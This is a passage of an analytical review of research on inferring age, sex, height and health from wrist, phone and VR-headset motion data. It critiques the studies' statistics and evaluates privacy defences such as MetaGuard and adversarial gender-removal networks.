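Raw wrist movement reveals far more. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) presents Sensori, a model that analyses a full day of acceleration data, and reports results for four large health studies. The table compares Sensori's predictions with those based only on the mean and standard deviation of the acceleration. For age and body-mass index (BMI), the table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

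| Health study | Sex, AUC: Sensori | Sex, AUC: two numbers | Age: Sensori | Age: two numbers | BMI: Sensori | BMI: two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.996 | 0.630 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | 0.969 | 0.636 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| English Longitudinal Study of Ageing | 0.988 | 0.600 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

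By the formula above, Sensori's results for sex correspond to an accuracy of 91% to 97%. That is better than the 82% from an exact height measurement, although a wrist sensor does not measure height. In Tricomi and colleagues' experiments, head movement without height revealed little about gender, but they had only short recordings of 34 people to learn from. A day of data includes thousands of arm movements and the wearer's patterns of rest and activity.

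Age predictions are less certain. With a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual age, the typical error is still about 55% as large as if the model guessed the average age for everyone.

Other sensors can estimate age more accurately. *BCG-FM* (2026), from the mattress company Eight Sleep, describes a model that uses a bed sensor to detect the small body movements caused by each heartbeat. For people aged 18 to 70, its age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average.

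### What remains in coarse data

An app that shares only the mean and spread of a day's acceleration reveals much less about its user. In the four health studies, these two numbers give an accuracy of 52% to 60% for sex and explain 9% to 18% of the variation in age.

However, Surma and colleagues found that the highest 15-second step count in each eight-hour period, just 21 numbers for the whole week, still gave an AUC of 0.74 for age. These numbers preserve the person's fastest walking pace, which an eight-hour total would not. Gender was harder to infer from coarse data. The highest count in each six-hour period gave a best AUC of 0.65, with about 61% accuracy. These results come from a single split of the data, so they are less reliable than the 0.78.

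Collecting data for longer can make up for some of the missing detail. Surma and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred age and gender from daily step totals alone, though it needed 259 consecutive days of data. An app that people keep on their phones for years could easily collect that much.

Combining several summaries can also reveal more than any one of them. *OpenMHC* (2026) includes tests in which a model must predict sex, age and BMI category from a week of iPhone and Apple Watch data, such as steps, distance, flights of stairs, heart rate and active energy. Dividing distance by steps gives average step length, which tends to increase with height. Active energy may reveal even more, because devices commonly calculate it from the weight, age and sex that the user entered. In one test, Google's Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, makes the predictions from a picture of the week's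 graphs, without any task-specific training. If that works well, an attacker would not need labelled recordings to train a model.

Summaries can also contain information about health. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) reports that a model of behavioural data from wearables detected heart failure with an AUC of 0.83 among men and 0.80 among women.

### An age check from five seconds of motion

Inferring age could also protect privacy. Many online services have to keep out children, and checking an identity document reveals far more than whether someone is old enough. In *A-GE*, Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026) propose checking age from the movement of a handheld phone instead. All three work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the system, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

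The user holds the phone as usual while it records acceleration and rotation for a few seconds. The software rejects the recording if the phone was lying on a table, the user tapped too hard or too many readings are missing. Otherwise, it calculates statistics, including the spread of the readings, how often they change sign and which frequencies dominate. A gradient-boosting model with 300 decision trees uses these to estimate the probability that the user has reached the required age, and the user passes if it is at least 50%. All of this happens on the phone, and the service receives only the result.

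Gharib and colleagues suspect that the model detects tiny involuntary movements, such as tremor, that depend on nerves and muscles. They offer little evidence for this. In a test of six people, the correlation between phone movement and brain activity in the same frequency range was only 0.19. The model might instead respond to hand size and strength, or to how patiently someone holds the phone. The check could work in any of these cases, but the cause affects which users it would misclassify.

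The researchers developed the system with 273 people aged 4 to 83 and tested it on 359 others aged 4 to 69. They separated the two groups before cutting up the recordings, which rules out the leakage that may have inflated the results for one-minute app use. The model was 89.0% accurate at telling whether someone was under 16 from one five-second recording. That matches 130 correct answers out of 146, the size of a balanced test with all 73 participants under 16 and 73 older ones. With a group of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 93%.

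Accuracy was 83.6% with one three-second recording and 87.7% with one six-second recording, but averaging the probabilities from two three-second recordings raised it to 91.1%. Accuracy varied only from 87.7% to 89.0% at sampling rates between 60 and 500 readings a second, so limiting how often apps can read the sensors, as Android does, would do little to prevent this kind of inference.

The highest accuracy for the age limit of 16 was 93.8%, using two four-second recordings at 300 readings a second. This figure is optimistic because it is the best of many combinations of these settings that the researchers tried on the test group. It represents only seven more correct answers than the 89.0% result. Accuracy was lower for higher age limits. At 21, it was about 77% with the standard five-second recording and 82.9% with the best combination.

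### How precise is the signal?

The same kind of recording is a poor guide to exact age. When Gharib and colleagues trained a model to estimate age in years, its average error was 8.5 years, and only a third of the estimates were within five years of the truth. They report a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives more weight to large mistakes, of 11.18 years and an R² of 0.309. From these two figures, it is possible to work out how well a model would do if it ignored the motion data and always guessed the average age:

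R² = 1 − (RMSE of the model)² / (RMSE of guessing the average)²

RMSE of guessing the average = 11.18 / √(1 − 0.309) ≈ 13.4 years

The motion data reduced the typical error by about a sixth, from 13.4 to 11.2 years. This test used 273 people, the same number as in the development group, rather than the 359 in the final test.

A signal this imprecise can still give 89% accuracy at an age limit of 16 because most participants were much younger or much older. The researchers' counts for each age limit show that 52 of the 73 participants under 16 were under 14. Only eight were 15, and only five of the older participants were 16. The result mainly shows that the model can separate children from adults. It gives very little evidence of whether the model can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which it would need to do to enforce that limit.

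This may also explain the weaker result with an age limit of 21, where the younger class includes 32 people aged 16 to 20. Their bodies and movements probably differ little from those of people in their early twenties. Gharib and colleagues caution that the mix of participants changes with each age limit, so the results do not show that 16 is a natural boundary.

The recordings also contained information about gender, which an age check does not need. Another model inferred gender with 72.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.807. That accuracy is more believable for handheld use than Ali's 98.2%. Models that predicted whether people were using their left or right hand, or their dominant hand, were right only 55% to 57% of the time.

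### Motion or identity documents?

The main argument for checking age by motion is that it requires little information. An identity document typically shows a name, date of birth, photograph and document number, any of which a service could store, lose or misuse. Estimating age from a face avoids the document but requires an image that could identify the user. Asking for a date of birth protects privacy but does not stop anyone from lying. A motion check needs no document or camera, so it could serve people who have no identity papers. It takes a few seconds, needs a few milliseconds of computing and works in a web browser.

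Digital credentials offer much of the same benefit with greater certainty. A trusted organisation checks the user's age once, and the user can then prove to any service that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. Gharib and colleagues object that the user still has to show the documents to that organisation. The choice is therefore between trusting an organisation with one's identity and accepting a much less reliable age check. The researchers acknowledge that A-GE should not replace identity checks where the law requires certainty.

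Children could also evade a motion check easily. A 13-year-old could ask an older sibling to hold the phone for five seconds. Someone with technical skills could feed in a recording of an adult or change the result before the phone sends it. A-GE assumes that neither technical attack happens and leaves protection against them to future work. Children can also use a parent's identity card, but they have to get hold of it first, and a service can compare its photograph with the user's face.

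The privacy benefit depends on the developer designing the app or website to keep the recordings on the phone, and users have no simple way to check this. If age checks of this kind became common, people would get used to giving websites access to their motion sensors, including websites that wanted the data for profiling. Gharib and colleagues tested how well the signal reveals exact age, gender and handedness, but they report no test of whether it could identify a user or link two visits by the same person. This gap is important because headset studies have identified users much more accurately than they have inferred attributes.

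Errors may also fall unevenly. In a balanced test with 32 people in each group, the results at the age limit of 16 were:

| Group | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Girls under 16 | 31 of 32 | 96.9% |
| Women and girls 16 or over | 24 of 32 | 75.0% |
| Boys under 16 | 28 of 32 | 87.5% |
| Men and boys 16 or over | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |

The model wrongly classified eight of the older female participants as under 16, compared with three of the older males. If it relies partly on hand size or strength, it would tend to classify female users as younger, which would explain the high accuracy for girls and the low accuracy for women. But the groups are small, so the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy among the women runs from 58% to 87%. The researchers recorded only age, gender and dominant hand, so the study cannot show how the check would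 classify people with Parkinson's disease or other conditions that affect movement. They also keep the full list of features secret, which makes it hard for others to investigate.

A motion check is easiest to justify as a first step on a service where mistakes do little harm and people who are turned away can prove their age another way. In the balanced test, 11 of 64 older participants would have needed that second check, and five of 64 children would have passed the first. A larger share of 15-year-olds would probably pass, and a larger share still if they knew that someone else could hold the phone.

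## How far can the reported accuracies be trusted?

Results from headset data differ on how accurately a model can infer a player's sex or gender. In the survey-based study of about a thousand *Beat Saber* players, the model classified sex correctly for 63% of players. Jarin and colleagues recorded 20 people in the same game and reported an F1 score of 94% for gender. A single cut-off on accurately measured height should be right for about 82% of people in a balanced group, which is better than the larger study's result but worse than the smaller study's.

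Vivek Nair, who led the larger study, told Fortune (2023) that "the easy ones for the model are age, gender, ethnicity, country". But in that study, the model did worse on sex than on age or height.

The two studies differ in their models, hardware, participants and scoring, so no single comparison can isolate the cause. Tricomi and colleagues observe that devices and interactions vary so much across the field that researchers have built a separate profiling method for each experiment. Rough calculations can still show which differences matter most.

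### The margin of error

The researchers tested each *Beat Saber* model on 20 players at a time, so each published percentage suggests how many answers it is based on. The 63.0% accuracy for sex fits 63 correct answers out of 100, from five rounds of testing. The 86.7% for height and 78.3% for age fit 52 and 47 correct answers out of 60, from three rounds each. Six rounds would also fit the height and age figures and would make them somewhat more precise.

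The standard error measures how far such a percentage typically strays from the true accuracy by chance. For a share p of n people, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 63 correct out of 100, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. The true accuracy usually lies within about two standard errors of the result, a range called the 95% confidence interval. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better for small groups.

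| Attribute | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 63 of 100 | 53–72% |
| Age | 47 of 60 | 66–87% |
| Height | 52 of 60 | 76–93% |

The intervals for height and sex do not overlap, so height was easier to infer than sex. The interval for age overlaps both, which explains why accuracy was higher for age than for height in the study's first run but lower in the later analysis. The first run's 85% accuracy for age meant 17 players out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 64% to 95%.

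The same player could also appear in several rounds, because the researchers drew a new random split each time. If they drew ten women per round from all 91 in the survey, five rounds would include about 40 different women rather than 50. Repeats among the 806 men would be rare. With about 89 different people instead of 100, the interval for sex widens by less than a point at each end, and the interval for height widens even less.

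Even the widened interval is well below 82%, so an unlucky choice of test players cannot by itself explain why the model did worse than a height cut-off.

The score of 94% is much less certain than it looks. Jarin and colleagues scored one-second windows rather than people, which they say reduces bias. Five minutes of *Beat Saber* from each of 20 people gives 6,000 windows, and if these were independent, the margin of error would be only 0.6 points. But every window from one person shows the same body. A standard formula converts such data into an equivalent number of independent observations:

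effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of windows, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person's windows, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With 300 windows per person and ρ at 0.9, 6,000 windows give as much information as about 22 independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, they give as much as about 40.

If the model was right about 19 of the 20 people, the confidence interval would run from 76% to 99%, which includes the 82% expected from height alone. A height cut-off that classifies 82% of the population correctly would be right for at least 19 of 20 randomly chosen people about one time in ten. The laboratory result may therefore reflect only height, in a group where height happened to separate men from women unusually well.

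### Why the larger study scored so low

Few of the *Beat Saber* players were women, and at most 71 were left for training. With 100 replays each, they could supply only 7,100 different recordings for a training set of 10,000. Training ran for up to 100 passes through the data, so the network could have processed about 14,000 recordings of each woman, nearly all of them repeats. This repetition makes it easy for the network to memorise individual women instead of learning what they have in common.

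However, 71 women are plenty for a simpler method. With a standard deviation of 7 cm, their average height has a standard error of only 0.8 cm, so a program using only headset height could have set its cut-off accurately. The Transformer received 21,504 numbers per recording and had to learn which ones mattered. The shortage of women probably hurt the results so much because the model was general-purpose. Running a height-only model on the same replays would test this explanation.

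Home equipment is another source of error. Half of the players used an Oculus Quest 2, 15% used a Valve Index and the rest used other devices. *Results of the 2023 Census of Beat Saber Users* (Nair, Radulov and O'Brien, 2023) also mentions that the game has a setting to adjust for height. If that setting affects the recorded positions, a player who chose the wrong value would appear taller or shorter than they are.

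A badly set floor level shifts every vertical position by the same amount. Kraiem and Davoust found that coordinated changes of this kind misled gender classifiers, and they warn that high accuracy under normal conditions does not guarantee robustness. A model trained in a laboratory, where someone checks the floor level, might therefore lose much of its accuracy in people's homes.

### The effect of leaving out the middle

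The *Beat Saber* height result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers usually left out players of middling height, which can raise the accuracy. Suppose players' heights follow a bell curve around the census median of 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 9 cm, and the errors in the model's height estimates have the same standard deviation. If the model has to place every player above or below 175 cm, including those of middling height, it will be right 75% of the time.

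Now leave out everyone between 170 and 180 cm, about 42% of the group. Because the errors and the heights have the same spread, the accuracy for the remaining players follows a simple formula:

accuracy = (1 + Φ(5/9)) / 2 ≈ 86%

This nearly matches the 86.7% in the study, although the model's estimates are no better than before. An attacker cannot leave out people of average height, because the attacker does not yet know who they are. If the same model had to classify everyone, it might be right about three times in four.

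An error of 9 cm would also explain about half of the gap between 82% and 63% in the accuracy for sex. If the average heights of men and women are 13 cm apart and the spread within each sex is 7 cm, as in the earlier example, the estimated heights would have a spread of √(7² + 9²) = 11.4 cm within each sex. The accuracy for sex would then be Φ(6.5/11.4), or about 72%, which is at the top of the confidence interval. Chance and the shortage of women could explain the rest of the gap. The 9 cm is only a value that fits the height result, but it shows that the study's figures for height and sex are compatible.

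### Why more recordings hardly help

A longer recording history cannot make up for these weaknesses, because many of the model's errors about a person recur in every recording.

A simple model can estimate how much further an attacker could get. Suppose the score for each recording has three parts: a signal μ that points towards the right answer, a deviation that stays the same in all of one player's recordings, and a deviation that changes from one recording to the next. If P and R are the variances of the two deviations, averaging n recordings reduces only R:

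accuracy = Φ(μ / √(P + R/n))

The accuracies for one recording and for 100 recordings determine the ratio of P to R. Setting n to infinity then gives the highest accuracy that averaging could reach.

| Attribute | One recording | 100 recordings, if errors were independent | 100 recordings, observed | Unlimited recordings, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 56.5% | 90% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| Age | 64.9% | over 99% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
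| Height | 76.5% | over 99% | 86.7% | 86.9% |

An attacker who collected the same player's replays for years would gain less than half a point of accuracy. A better model or a different kind of data could improve accuracy more.

### Doubtful labels

Researchers can only measure accuracy against the labels they have, and the *Beat Saber* labels came from an online survey. BeatLeader announced it on social media, in English only. Respondents were unpaid but could add an achievement to their BeatLeader profile. Nair and colleagues asked them for their height, as well as the exact length of each arm and their average reaction time in milliseconds, which few people know.

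Careless answers distort the smaller class most. If 2% of the men had ticked "female", by mistake or as a joke, about 16 of the 91 people recorded as women would have been men. A model with a true accuracy of 82% would then have scored about 76%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a 2% error rate would not be surprising in an online survey.

The two-answer format also excludes the 82 players who chose neither "male" nor "female", almost as many as chose "female", so the published accuracy does not cover them. A model with only these two answers will still label each of them "male" or "female".

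### Hidden proxies

A model can also score well by detecting something correlated with the attribute. According to Fortune, the *Beat Saber* models could infer marital status with more than 70% accuracy. Of the 959 players who answered that question, 896 had never married. The other 63 were probably older on average, so a model could do well by estimating age.

Age may have its own proxies, and the census lets us check one of them, overall skill. Nair and colleagues found that younger players performed better, so a model could use skill to predict age, but the correlation between age and performance was only −0.12. If both followed bell curves, a program that labeled the better half of players "younger" would be right about 54% of the time, far below the age model's 78.3%. Overall skill therefore cannot explain much of the model's accuracy.

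The way players hold their controllers is harder to rule out. Of 475 standalone-headset players who described their grip, 154 used the "claw grip", which is popular with strong players. A different grip can change the recorded angle of the controller in every reading. If younger players favour the claw grip, a model could use it to infer age, but that model would fail in any game where people hold the controllers normally.

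Jarin and colleagues avoided hardware differences by using the same headset model for everyone, but in a group of only 20 people, unrelated attributes can easily coincide. If two unrelated attributes each divided the group into two sets of ten, the divisions would match for at least 14 people about 18% of the time. The study covers 28 attributes besides gender, so about five of them could match gender this closely by chance. A model that had learned to infer gender would then seem to infer those five as well.

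### When one answer is much more common

Some of the high scores could be matched by giving every participant the most common answer. In the study by Jarin and colleagues, 16 of the 20 participants described themselves as organised. A program that gave this answer for everyone would have an F1 of 89% for the "organised" class. The reported scores from body motion range from 70% to 95%, and only three of the seven exceed 89%. For stress, 13 people answered yes and four answered no, so always answering yes would give an F1 of 87% for that answer. The seven reported stress scores average 86%. If these are F1 scores for the more common answer, which the paper does not specify, they provide no evidence that movement reveals stress.

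Researchers can correct for this by testing on equal numbers from each class, as the *Beat Saber* study did. But if a class is rare in practice, a model that does well in a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the people it assigns to that class.

Take an app with 1,000 users, of whom 50 are under 18, and a model that is right about 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It flags 45 of the 50 minors. It also flags 95 of the 950 adults. Of the 140 people it flags, only 45 are minors, or 32%. In general, if a share r of users belongs to a class and the model is right with probability a in both classes, the share of its flags that are correct is

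r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a))

The same problem affects inferring the sex of *Beat Saber* players, only about a tenth of whom were women. The next table shows how often a prediction of "woman" would be correct at three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy for both sexes | Correct "woman" answers if half of users are women | Correct "woman" answers if 10% are women |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 16% |
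| 82% | 82% | 34% |
| 94% | 94% | 64% |

At the accuracy found in the larger study, five out of six players the model labelled as women would be men. An attacker could make the labels more reliable by applying them only to the players the model rates most likely to be women, but would then miss more of the women.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on the purpose. An advertiser trying to reach minors would find them more than six times as often among flagged users as among all users, but a service that closed every flagged account would lock out about two adults for every minor.

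The 90% in this example is hypothetical, because neither headset study tested minors. The *Beat Saber* survey did not invite them, but some may have answered anyway. Of the 955 players who gave their education, 345 had not finished high school, which is a high share for adults.

### How thin the evidence is

More studies would help settle these questions. Ibragimov and colleagues classified 62 attack papers, and only eight concern demographic characteristics. Those eight did not come from eight independent teams, because the escape-room and *Beat Saber* studies share several researchers. Only seven of the 62 examine more than one kind of privacy risk, which makes it hard to compare identification and attribute inference on the same data.

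Research on identifying users suggests that results from one app may not carry over to another. *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications* (2025) tested two models on people who used several applications. The models identified people accurately within one application but had only limited success across applications. Linking a flight-simulator user to the same person's *Beat Saber* recordings may therefore be harder than the high identification rates within single apps suggest.

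Attribute inference might carry over to other apps better when it relies on body size than when it relies on how people swing at blocks, because a person's height doesn't change between apps.

### Which findings hold up

The evidence is strongest for the height of people who stand. In the escape-room study, 38 of 50 estimates (76%) were within 5 cm, with a confidence interval of 63% to 86%, far above the 38% expected from guessing. This result also has a simple physical explanation that does not depend on who took part. The finding that sitting hides height is similarly solid, because Jarin and colleagues observed the same people in standing and seated apps.

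For sex, the *Beat Saber* result is only modestly better than chance, and the height calculation suggests that a more suitable model could do better. With equal numbers of men and women, an accuracy of about 63% to 82% is reasonable to expect for strangers who stand while they play. A model that also made good use of movement could exceed this range, but a score from 20 people is too uncertain to show that any model has done so.

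The evidence on age is mixed. The *Beat Saber* model separated younger from older adults better than chance, and the confidence interval for its accuracy starts at 66%. But it is unclear whether the model detected age itself or habits and equipment that go with it. In the escape-room study, every age estimate was within 1.5 years, but this is weak evidence until someone repeats the result with a larger and more varied group.

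## Which technical defences hide these attributes, and what do they cost?

Height is the attribute models infer most reliably from a standing user, and the easiest for software to disguise. A program can make a player seem six centimetres shorter by changing a few numbers in each reading before sending it. Sex and age also affect how a person moves, and hiding those effects requires altering movement data that the app may need.

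Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and sorted them by where the defence acts. In three, the defence changes the user's actual movement or obstructs a sensor, for example with unusual footwear. In another 27, it alters the live data before apps or other users receive them, and in the other 20 it alters stored recordings before release. Only physical defences work against the device maker, whose software handles the readings first. Sitting down is the easiest of these and hides standing height from everyone, but it rules out many games.

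Most of the 50 papers aim to prevent identification, and only six cover demographic characteristics such as sex and age. The tests are often lenient, with 26 papers considering only an oblivious adversary, who does not know that a defence is in use and applies a model trained on ordinary recordings. Another 11 consider only an adaptive adversary, and five consider both. An adaptive adversary knows about the defence, runs labelled recordings through it and trains a new model on the result. Anyone who can obtain a copy of the defence can do this, so tests against adaptive adversaries are a better guide to how well a defence works.

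### Withholding or coarsening the data

The simplest defence is to send less data. Permission settings can withhold a whole sensor's data. A more selective method, called body-relative coordinates, gives each controller's position relative to the headset instead of the room, which keeps the movement but removes the height above the floor.

Body-relative positions remove the most direct measure of height but still reveal body size. If a player's headset is 161 cm above the floor and her controllers hang at 75 cm, the body-relative stream places them 86 cm below her head. For someone of the same proportions who is 10% taller, the distance would be 95 cm. To remove this clue, the software has to divide every distance by the user's own size, so that everyone seems to have the same build. The positions then no longer match the virtual room. A tall player who grasps a door handle may appear on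 other people's screens to stop short of it.

Other proposals drop position data. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, cite one study in which sending only joint rotations made users 75% less identifiable, and another in which sending velocities cut identification accuracy by 57%. They also cite a third team that recommends using body-relative velocity and acceleration to identify people, because this increased accuracy. One possible reason is that these measures don't depend on where in the room each player stands. An attacker can also add up velocities to recover the shape of every movement, though not its starting point.

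These figures are for identifying people. Removing height data seems to help hide gender mainly in short recordings, since a full day of wrist movement was enough to infer sex accurately without measuring height.

Sending fewer readings per second gives limited protection. Malekzadeh and colleagues reduced phone recordings from 50 readings a second to five. Identification accuracy among 24 people fell from 96.2% to 13.5%, while the F1 score for recognising activities fell only from 92.5% to 88.0%. However, the identification model was trained on full-rate recordings, so an attacker who retrained it on the slower ones would probably identify people more accurately. Slower sampling also barely affected the phone-based age check.

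### Noise with a mathematical limit

Another approach sends complete data but makes certain values wrong by a controlled amount. Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, describe MetaGuard, a plug-in for headset apps built with the Unity game engine. It relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released value can reveal about the true one. A random procedure M that turns a true height into a released height is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two true heights h and h′ and any set S of possible outputs,

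Pr[M(h) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(h′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0, the released height would not depend on the user's true height, so it would reveal nothing about it. At ε = 1, any given released height is at most about 2.7 times as likely for one user as for another. At ε = 5, that limit is about 148.

This also limits what an attacker can infer. If a user is equally likely to be a man or a woman and the attacker has only the released value, the attacker's accuracy cannot exceed

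e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

That is 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and over 99% at ε = 5, so large values of ε guarantee very little privacy.

MetaGuard generates the released height with the bounded Laplace mechanism. For height, the lower bound l is 149.6 cm and the upper bound u is 182.6 cm. MetaGuard treats anyone outside this range as if they were at the nearest bound. It then draws a random height x between the bounds, with a probability density proportional to

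exp(−ε |x − h| / (u − l))

Values near the true height are the most likely, and a larger ε clusters the values more tightly around it. The bounds prevent absurd results such as a negative height.

The range u − l is 33 cm. For a user who is 172 cm tall, a released height of 166 cm is exp(−5 × 6/33) = 40% as likely as 172 cm at ε = 5, and 83% as likely at ε = 1. Integrating the density gives a 60% chance that the released height is within 5 cm of the true height at ε = 5, 49% at ε = 3 and 37% at ε = 1. A height picked uniformly at random from the whole range would be that close 30% of the time.

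Suppose a user's headset is 172 cm above the floor when they stand upright, and MetaGuard draws a false height of 166 cm. MetaGuard treats the headset's standing height as the user's height, so it multiplies the headset's vertical position by 166/172, or 0.965. The app then receives 166 cm when the user stands, 96.5 cm when they crouch so that the headset is at 100 cm, and zero when the headset is on the floor. Subtracting 6 cm throughout would be simpler, but a headset on the floor would then appear at −6 cm, which would reveal the offset.

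### Why the noise must not change

MetaGuard draws the height once, at the start of a session. If it drew new noise for every reading, an attacker could remove the noise by averaging. For independent noise with a standard deviation of s, the average of n readings has a typical error of

s / √n

If each reading gets fresh noise, an attacker can average most of it out. Ordinary, unbounded Laplace noise at ε = 5 has a standard deviation of √2 × 33/5 = 9.3 cm, but averaging one minute of readings at 60 a second reduces the error to 9.3/√3,600, or about 0.16 cm. Bounded noise biases the average, but an attacker who knows the mechanism can correct for that. The differential privacy guarantee also weakens with each reading, because the ε values of successive releases add up. After 3,600 releases at ε = 5, the total is 18,000, which guarantees practically no privacy. Fresh noise would also make the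 avatar shake violently.

With a single fixed factor, averaging gives the attacker a more precise estimate of the altered height, 166 cm, but does not bring them closer to the real height, 172 cm.

MetaGuard normally draws a new false height for each session so that nobody can match two sessions by apparent height. But if the player uses the same account name, an attacker can match the sessions anyway and average the heights to estimate the true one. With unbounded noise, averaging 25 sessions at ε = 5 would reduce the error from 9.3 cm to about 1.9 cm. MetaGuard also lets users keep one false height permanently, which protects their true height but allows others to recognise them by the false one. That seems the better choice for someone more worried about profiling than about being recognised.

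### What MetaGuard achieved

Nair and colleagues replayed the recordings of 30 people from the escape-room study through MetaGuard and ran the original attacks on the output. Each privacy level has its own ε for each attribute, and the table shows the ε for height.

| Privacy level | ε for height | Height within 5 cm | Gender correct | Age within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 100% | 100% |
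| Low | 5 | 53% | 76.5% | 42% |
| Medium | 3 | 45% | 70.5% | 36% |
| High | 1 | 33% | 57.2% | 24% |

The measured results for height are a little below the 60%, 49% and 37% in the worked example, as expected given the attack's own errors. At the high level, an attacker would do better by guessing the average height for everyone, which should succeed for about 38% of people. The attack treated the false heights as real, so an attacker who adapted to the defence would do at least somewhat better than the results in the table.

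The original attack inferred gender mainly from the player's voice, and MetaGuard changed the pitch of the voice as well as the body measurements, so the gender results do not show how well noise hides sex in movement. The age results have a similar problem because the attack used reaction time and puzzle performance, and its perfect score was already doubtful.

The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the measured protection. The gender attack used height, wingspan, the distance between the pupils and voice pitch. At the high privacy level, their ε values are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.1, which add up to 2.6. With that total, the guarantee allows an attacker up to 93% accuracy on a group with equal numbers of men and women. At the low privacy level, the total is 19, and the guarantee allows almost 100% accuracy. The measured accuracies of 57% and 76.5% depend on the particular attack used.

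A better attack might use clues that MetaGuard leaves in place. The published height defence moves the headset and controllers up or down by the same amount, and the wingspan defence changes only horizontal positions. The vertical distance from head to hands therefore stays correct, and when a player's arms hang down, it depends on body size. An attacker could in principle also estimate the scaling factor from a jump. Gravity accelerates everyone equally, so a head that seems to accelerate 3.5% too slowly on the way down suggests a factor of 0.965. Nair and colleagues tested neither attack.

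### What MetaGuard costs the player

The player has to control a virtual body that differs slightly from their own, with an average change in wingspan of 4.5 cm at the medium level. Nair and colleagues argue that people adapt to such changes easily, citing earlier research in which users learned to control unfamiliar virtual bodies. They still suggest switching off the wingspan and arm-length defences in *Beat Saber*, where they interfere with play.

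Some defences are more intrusive. To hide a player's handedness, MetaGuard sometimes mirrors the virtual world, which makes all text appear backwards. To disguise reaction time, it delays the data by up to 100 milliseconds at the high level.

Only the paper's two main authors, one a novice and one an expert, tried MetaGuard when choosing the noise levels. The results from recordings also depend on the assumption that people would have moved the same way with the defence switched on. User studies are often missing for defences that act physically or on live data. Ibragimov and colleagues counted 30 such defences, and only ten of the papers include one.

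### Teaching a network to remove gender

Noise works well when a single number, such as height, carries most of the information. In phone data, information about gender is spread over the whole signal. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences*, trained a neural network to remove it while preserving what an activity tracker needs. The system works in three steps:

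1. A first network learns to recognise both gender and activity from short stretches of accelerometer and gyroscope data.
2. The researchers freeze this network and place a second one in front of it. The second network takes in the sensor data and outputs altered data of the same size.
3. Training adjusts the second network so that the first still recognises the activity but gives a probability of 0.5 for each gender.

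The target is 0.5 because an attacker could reverse the answers of a model that is always wrong and get every one right.

The researchers used MotionSense (24 people) and MobiAct (48 people), two datasets of people who walked, jogged and climbed stairs with a phone in a pocket. In one test, the training and test data came from the same people. In a stricter, user-disjoint test, they kept a quarter of the people out of the training data. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

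| Dataset and test | Gender: original | Gender: altered | Activity: original | Activity: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, same people | 95.2 | 49.3 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| MotionSense, new people | 75.4 | 52.2 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| MobiAct, same people | 93.7 | 49.8 | 94.3 | 90.5 |
| MobiAct, new people | 66.2 | 45.5 | 70.5 | 65.0 |

The defence reduced accuracy in recognising activities by between one and six points. For new people, there was less to hide than the 90% figures suggest. Two-thirds of the MobiAct participants were men, so always guessing "man" would have been right about as often as the model was on the original data. The clearest result is the drop in gender-inference accuracy from 75.4% to 52.2% for new people in MotionSense.

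The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, training a new classifier on altered MotionSense recordings with the correct gender labels. It extracted almost no useful information. This is encouraging, but the test involved only 24 people and one type of network. Removing gender information also hid some information about height. The error in a simple height estimate rose by nearly 25%, probably because height and gender are closely related. In these datasets, height alone predicted gender with 81% accuracy, close to the 82% in the earlier example.

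In the 2019 paper, Malekzadeh and colleagues combined two such networks. One replaces data from activities the user wants to keep private, here jogging, with data that resemble standing still. The other removes information about the person. Together they reduced the accuracy of gender inference from 98.9% to 45.0% and the recognition of jogging from 99.3% to 0.2%. Among the activities meant to be preserved, walking was affected most, with recognition falling from 99.7% to 89.4%. When the researchers gave more weight to preserving activities, recognition of walking rose to 94.8% and gender accuracy fell to 39.0%. That lower gender accuracy is weaker protection, because an attacker who reversed the answers would be right 61% of the time. The classifiers in this test were trained on unaltered data, so the adversary was oblivious to the defence.

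### Deep motion masking

A headset defence has to alter each reading almost immediately, because delays can make users feel sick. It also cannot use later readings, whereas an attacker can analyse the whole session afterwards.

In a 2023 paper, Nair and colleagues trained a neural network to identify *Beat Saber* players from 30 seconds of movement, recorded 30 times a second. The network summarises each second and then combines the 30 summaries. Earlier models used fixed statistics, such as the mean and maximum of each second, but this one learns what to measure. It identified players from a group of 500 with over 90% accuracy, even when existing defences had altered the data. MetaGuard had seemed far more effective against an older model, cutting its accuracy from 94% to 16% at MetaGuard's lowest setting, but that test used a much larger group of 55,541 people.

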